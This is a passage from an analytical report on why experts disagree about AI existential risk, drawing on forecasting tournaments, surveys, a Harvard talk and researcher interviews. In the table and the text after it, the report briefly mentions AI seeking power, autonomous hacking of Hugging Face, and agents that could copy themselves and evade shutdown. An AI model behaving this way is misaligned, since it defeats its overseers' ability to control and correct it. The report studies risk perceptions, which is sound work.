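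Even if participants agreed on a fact, they would not always agree on the risk. The worried participants gave a median 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2071, and the sceptics gave 2%. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger. Eight thought it would be a sign of less danger, because it might mean that people had learned to control very capable AI. The other four thought it would make no difference.

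### Which claim is the extraordinary one

Rosenberg and colleagues came to think that much of the disagreement was about matters other than AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics found it extraordinary that AI would kill everyone, and worried participants found it extraordinary that people would go on living safely beside machines cleverer than themselves. Sceptics counted the steps that would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while worried participants counted the steps that would have to go right to avoid one, much as one of Carlsmith's reviewers had recommended.

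The best evidence for this concerns whom each side trusts. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030, while for the worried group it was whether leading alignment researchers would become less worried. The typical sceptic would not change their estimate at all if the alignment researchers changed theirs. Participants presumably thought that people who reason well would have a good reason for changing their minds, but the two sides disagreed about who reasons well.

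This explanation has been tested less than the others. The team judged a detailed analysis of outlook to be beyond the project's scope, so "outlook" is partly a label for whatever remained after the other explanations failed. The differences within each group are also a reason for caution. The most worried sceptic's estimate was 20,000 times the least worried sceptic's, though the two presumably shared much of the same outlook.

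### What has happened since 2023

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but events have already provided evidence on several of them. For comparison with the estimates in the third column, the worried group started with a median of 25% and the sceptics with 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance given (worried / sceptics) | Estimate of catastrophe if it happens (worried / sceptics) | Position in December 2026 |
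|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | Apparently yes |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.2% | Half met |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | Not yet |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | Looks unlikely |
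| AI causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | 17% / 3% | 32% / 0.25% | No known case |

The list of mathematical problems included the Millennium Prize problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of that hypothesis with AI in November 2026 should therefore count, once a panel confirms that AI supplied key parts of it. The sceptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the worried group had, and both groups had said it would barely change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. But AI's results in mathematics helped change Paul Christiano's view of the danger this year.

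The attack on Hugging Face clearly meets the first half of the power-seeking question, which lists autonomous hacking as an example. The second half requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system, and OpenAI's pause in some of its work probably doesn't qualify.

METR concluded that AI companies' own agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. This is closer to the finding that would matter most to both sides, but it does not fully meet the question's criteria, which require all three abilities to work in the real world or in a close imitation of it.

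Christiano and Nate Soares are two of the five alignment researchers, and neither seems to have become less worried. The other three would probably all have to halve their estimates for the answer to this question to be yes.

### Tool or agent

The 22 participants knew the arguments well, but not everyone who works on AI does. Field surveyed 111 experts about their beliefs and which AI safety ideas they had come across. Those who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Field calls this view seeing AI as a controllable tool. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

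These are clusters of beliefs, and people do not always fit neatly into one. In Field's sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Field reports that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. His abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The least worried respondents tended to be the least familiar with these concepts. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared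 with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The data fit the reverse explanation equally well, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety than people who find the idea silly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² = 0.053).

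A handful of people may account for part of the link between knowing AI safety terms and taking the risks seriously. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, ten people at most, and most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge that also supported Field's work. They know the terms because of their job, and they were far less likely than the others to think the risks overstated. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field wrote to took part, and those who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to respond.

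Respondents can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. Most were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced systems, which is close to what the term means.

Field also included a small experiment, which can separate cause from effect better than a correlation can. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment would probably have missed a modest effect. The result still counts against the idea that reading one good article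 would change most sceptics' minds.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer and livelier introduction had a clearer effect. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 audience members before and after the event.

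The question was almost the same as one AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2023, about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The researchers' median answer was 5%. The listeners' median answer was in the range from 40% to 60% before Soares spoke, and from 60% to 80% afterwards. However, 54 of the 89 listeners gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

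| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The more people had already heard, the less they changed their views. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, after only an hour. The experts' decline is based on only two people, so it may mean nothing.

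The study had no comparison group, and one of its two researchers was the speaker trying to persuade the audience. The audience answered right after the talk, when the wish to agree with a speaker is strongest, and nobody asked them again a month later. The study shows that a good advocate can shift beginners' views in an evening, though a good sceptic might have shifted them the other way.

Before the talk, audience members' familiarity with the arguments did not predict how worried they were. This seems to contradict Field's finding, but people who knew little about AI risk and did not worry about it had no reason to attend a talk on a book with that title. The newcomers who came were probably more anxious than most newcomers, so this result can't show whether knowledge and worry go together elsewhere.

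### Companies and universities

In August and September 2025, Field and two colleagues also interviewed 25 researchers at length about whether AI will take over AI research and then improve itself ever faster. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of such self-improvement.

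Most researchers at the leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles. Those interviewed offered explanations for the split. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another turn out false, and their managers encouraged them to discuss runaway progress. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI and worked in a culture that rewards criticism. One said that a researcher who raised such ideas at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

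Neither companies nor universities are neutral environments. Companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Some interviewees pointed out that believers leave universities to join companies, so the two groups could differ even if working at a company never changed anyone's mind.

The interviews cannot show how wide the split is. Field and colleagues found the 182 people they invited partly by searching for papers on self-improving AI and partly through their own contacts, so they were unlikely to include academics who never think about the subject. The much larger LEAP panel showed hardly any split by profession, though few of its members worked at leading AI companies. The interviewees' views about the technology were better supported. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI,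 which fits the poor judgement that agents showed in this year's tests.

### Fact, outlook, exposure and who is asked

Some of the disagreement is about facts that nobody can check yet, such as when AI will surpass people at everything, whether it will acquire dangerous goals and how well societies will respond. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about the same kinds of question. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates factual premises from causal, definitional and moral ones. For example, two people can agree on what happened in the attack on Hugging Face but disagree about its cause, with one blaming careless security and the other blaming the way developers train agents.

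Differences of outlook are harder to measure because they affect what people believe the facts are. Someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments will also tend to expect powerful AI later and to see less danger in it. The most direct evidence that outlook matters comes from 22 people's replies about whose change of mind would count.

Lack of exposure to the arguments explains less of the disagreement than Field supposes. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%. The institute's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and remained sceptics. Exposure seems to affect mainly beginners, and whether it raises or lowers their estimates may depend on who presents the arguments.

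Of the factors measured so far, who is asked makes the largest difference. The Harvard audience's starting median was ten times that of AI researchers, although part of that gap must come from an added instruction to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The Statement on AI Risk allows a cleaner comparison because several surveys have quoted it word for word. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with it, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinions may have shifted between those dates, but hardly by enough to explain the 53-point gap between the two Harvard groups. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its participants by their estimates, taking sceptics from below 1% and looking for worried participants above 10%, so a wide gap was certain before discussions began.
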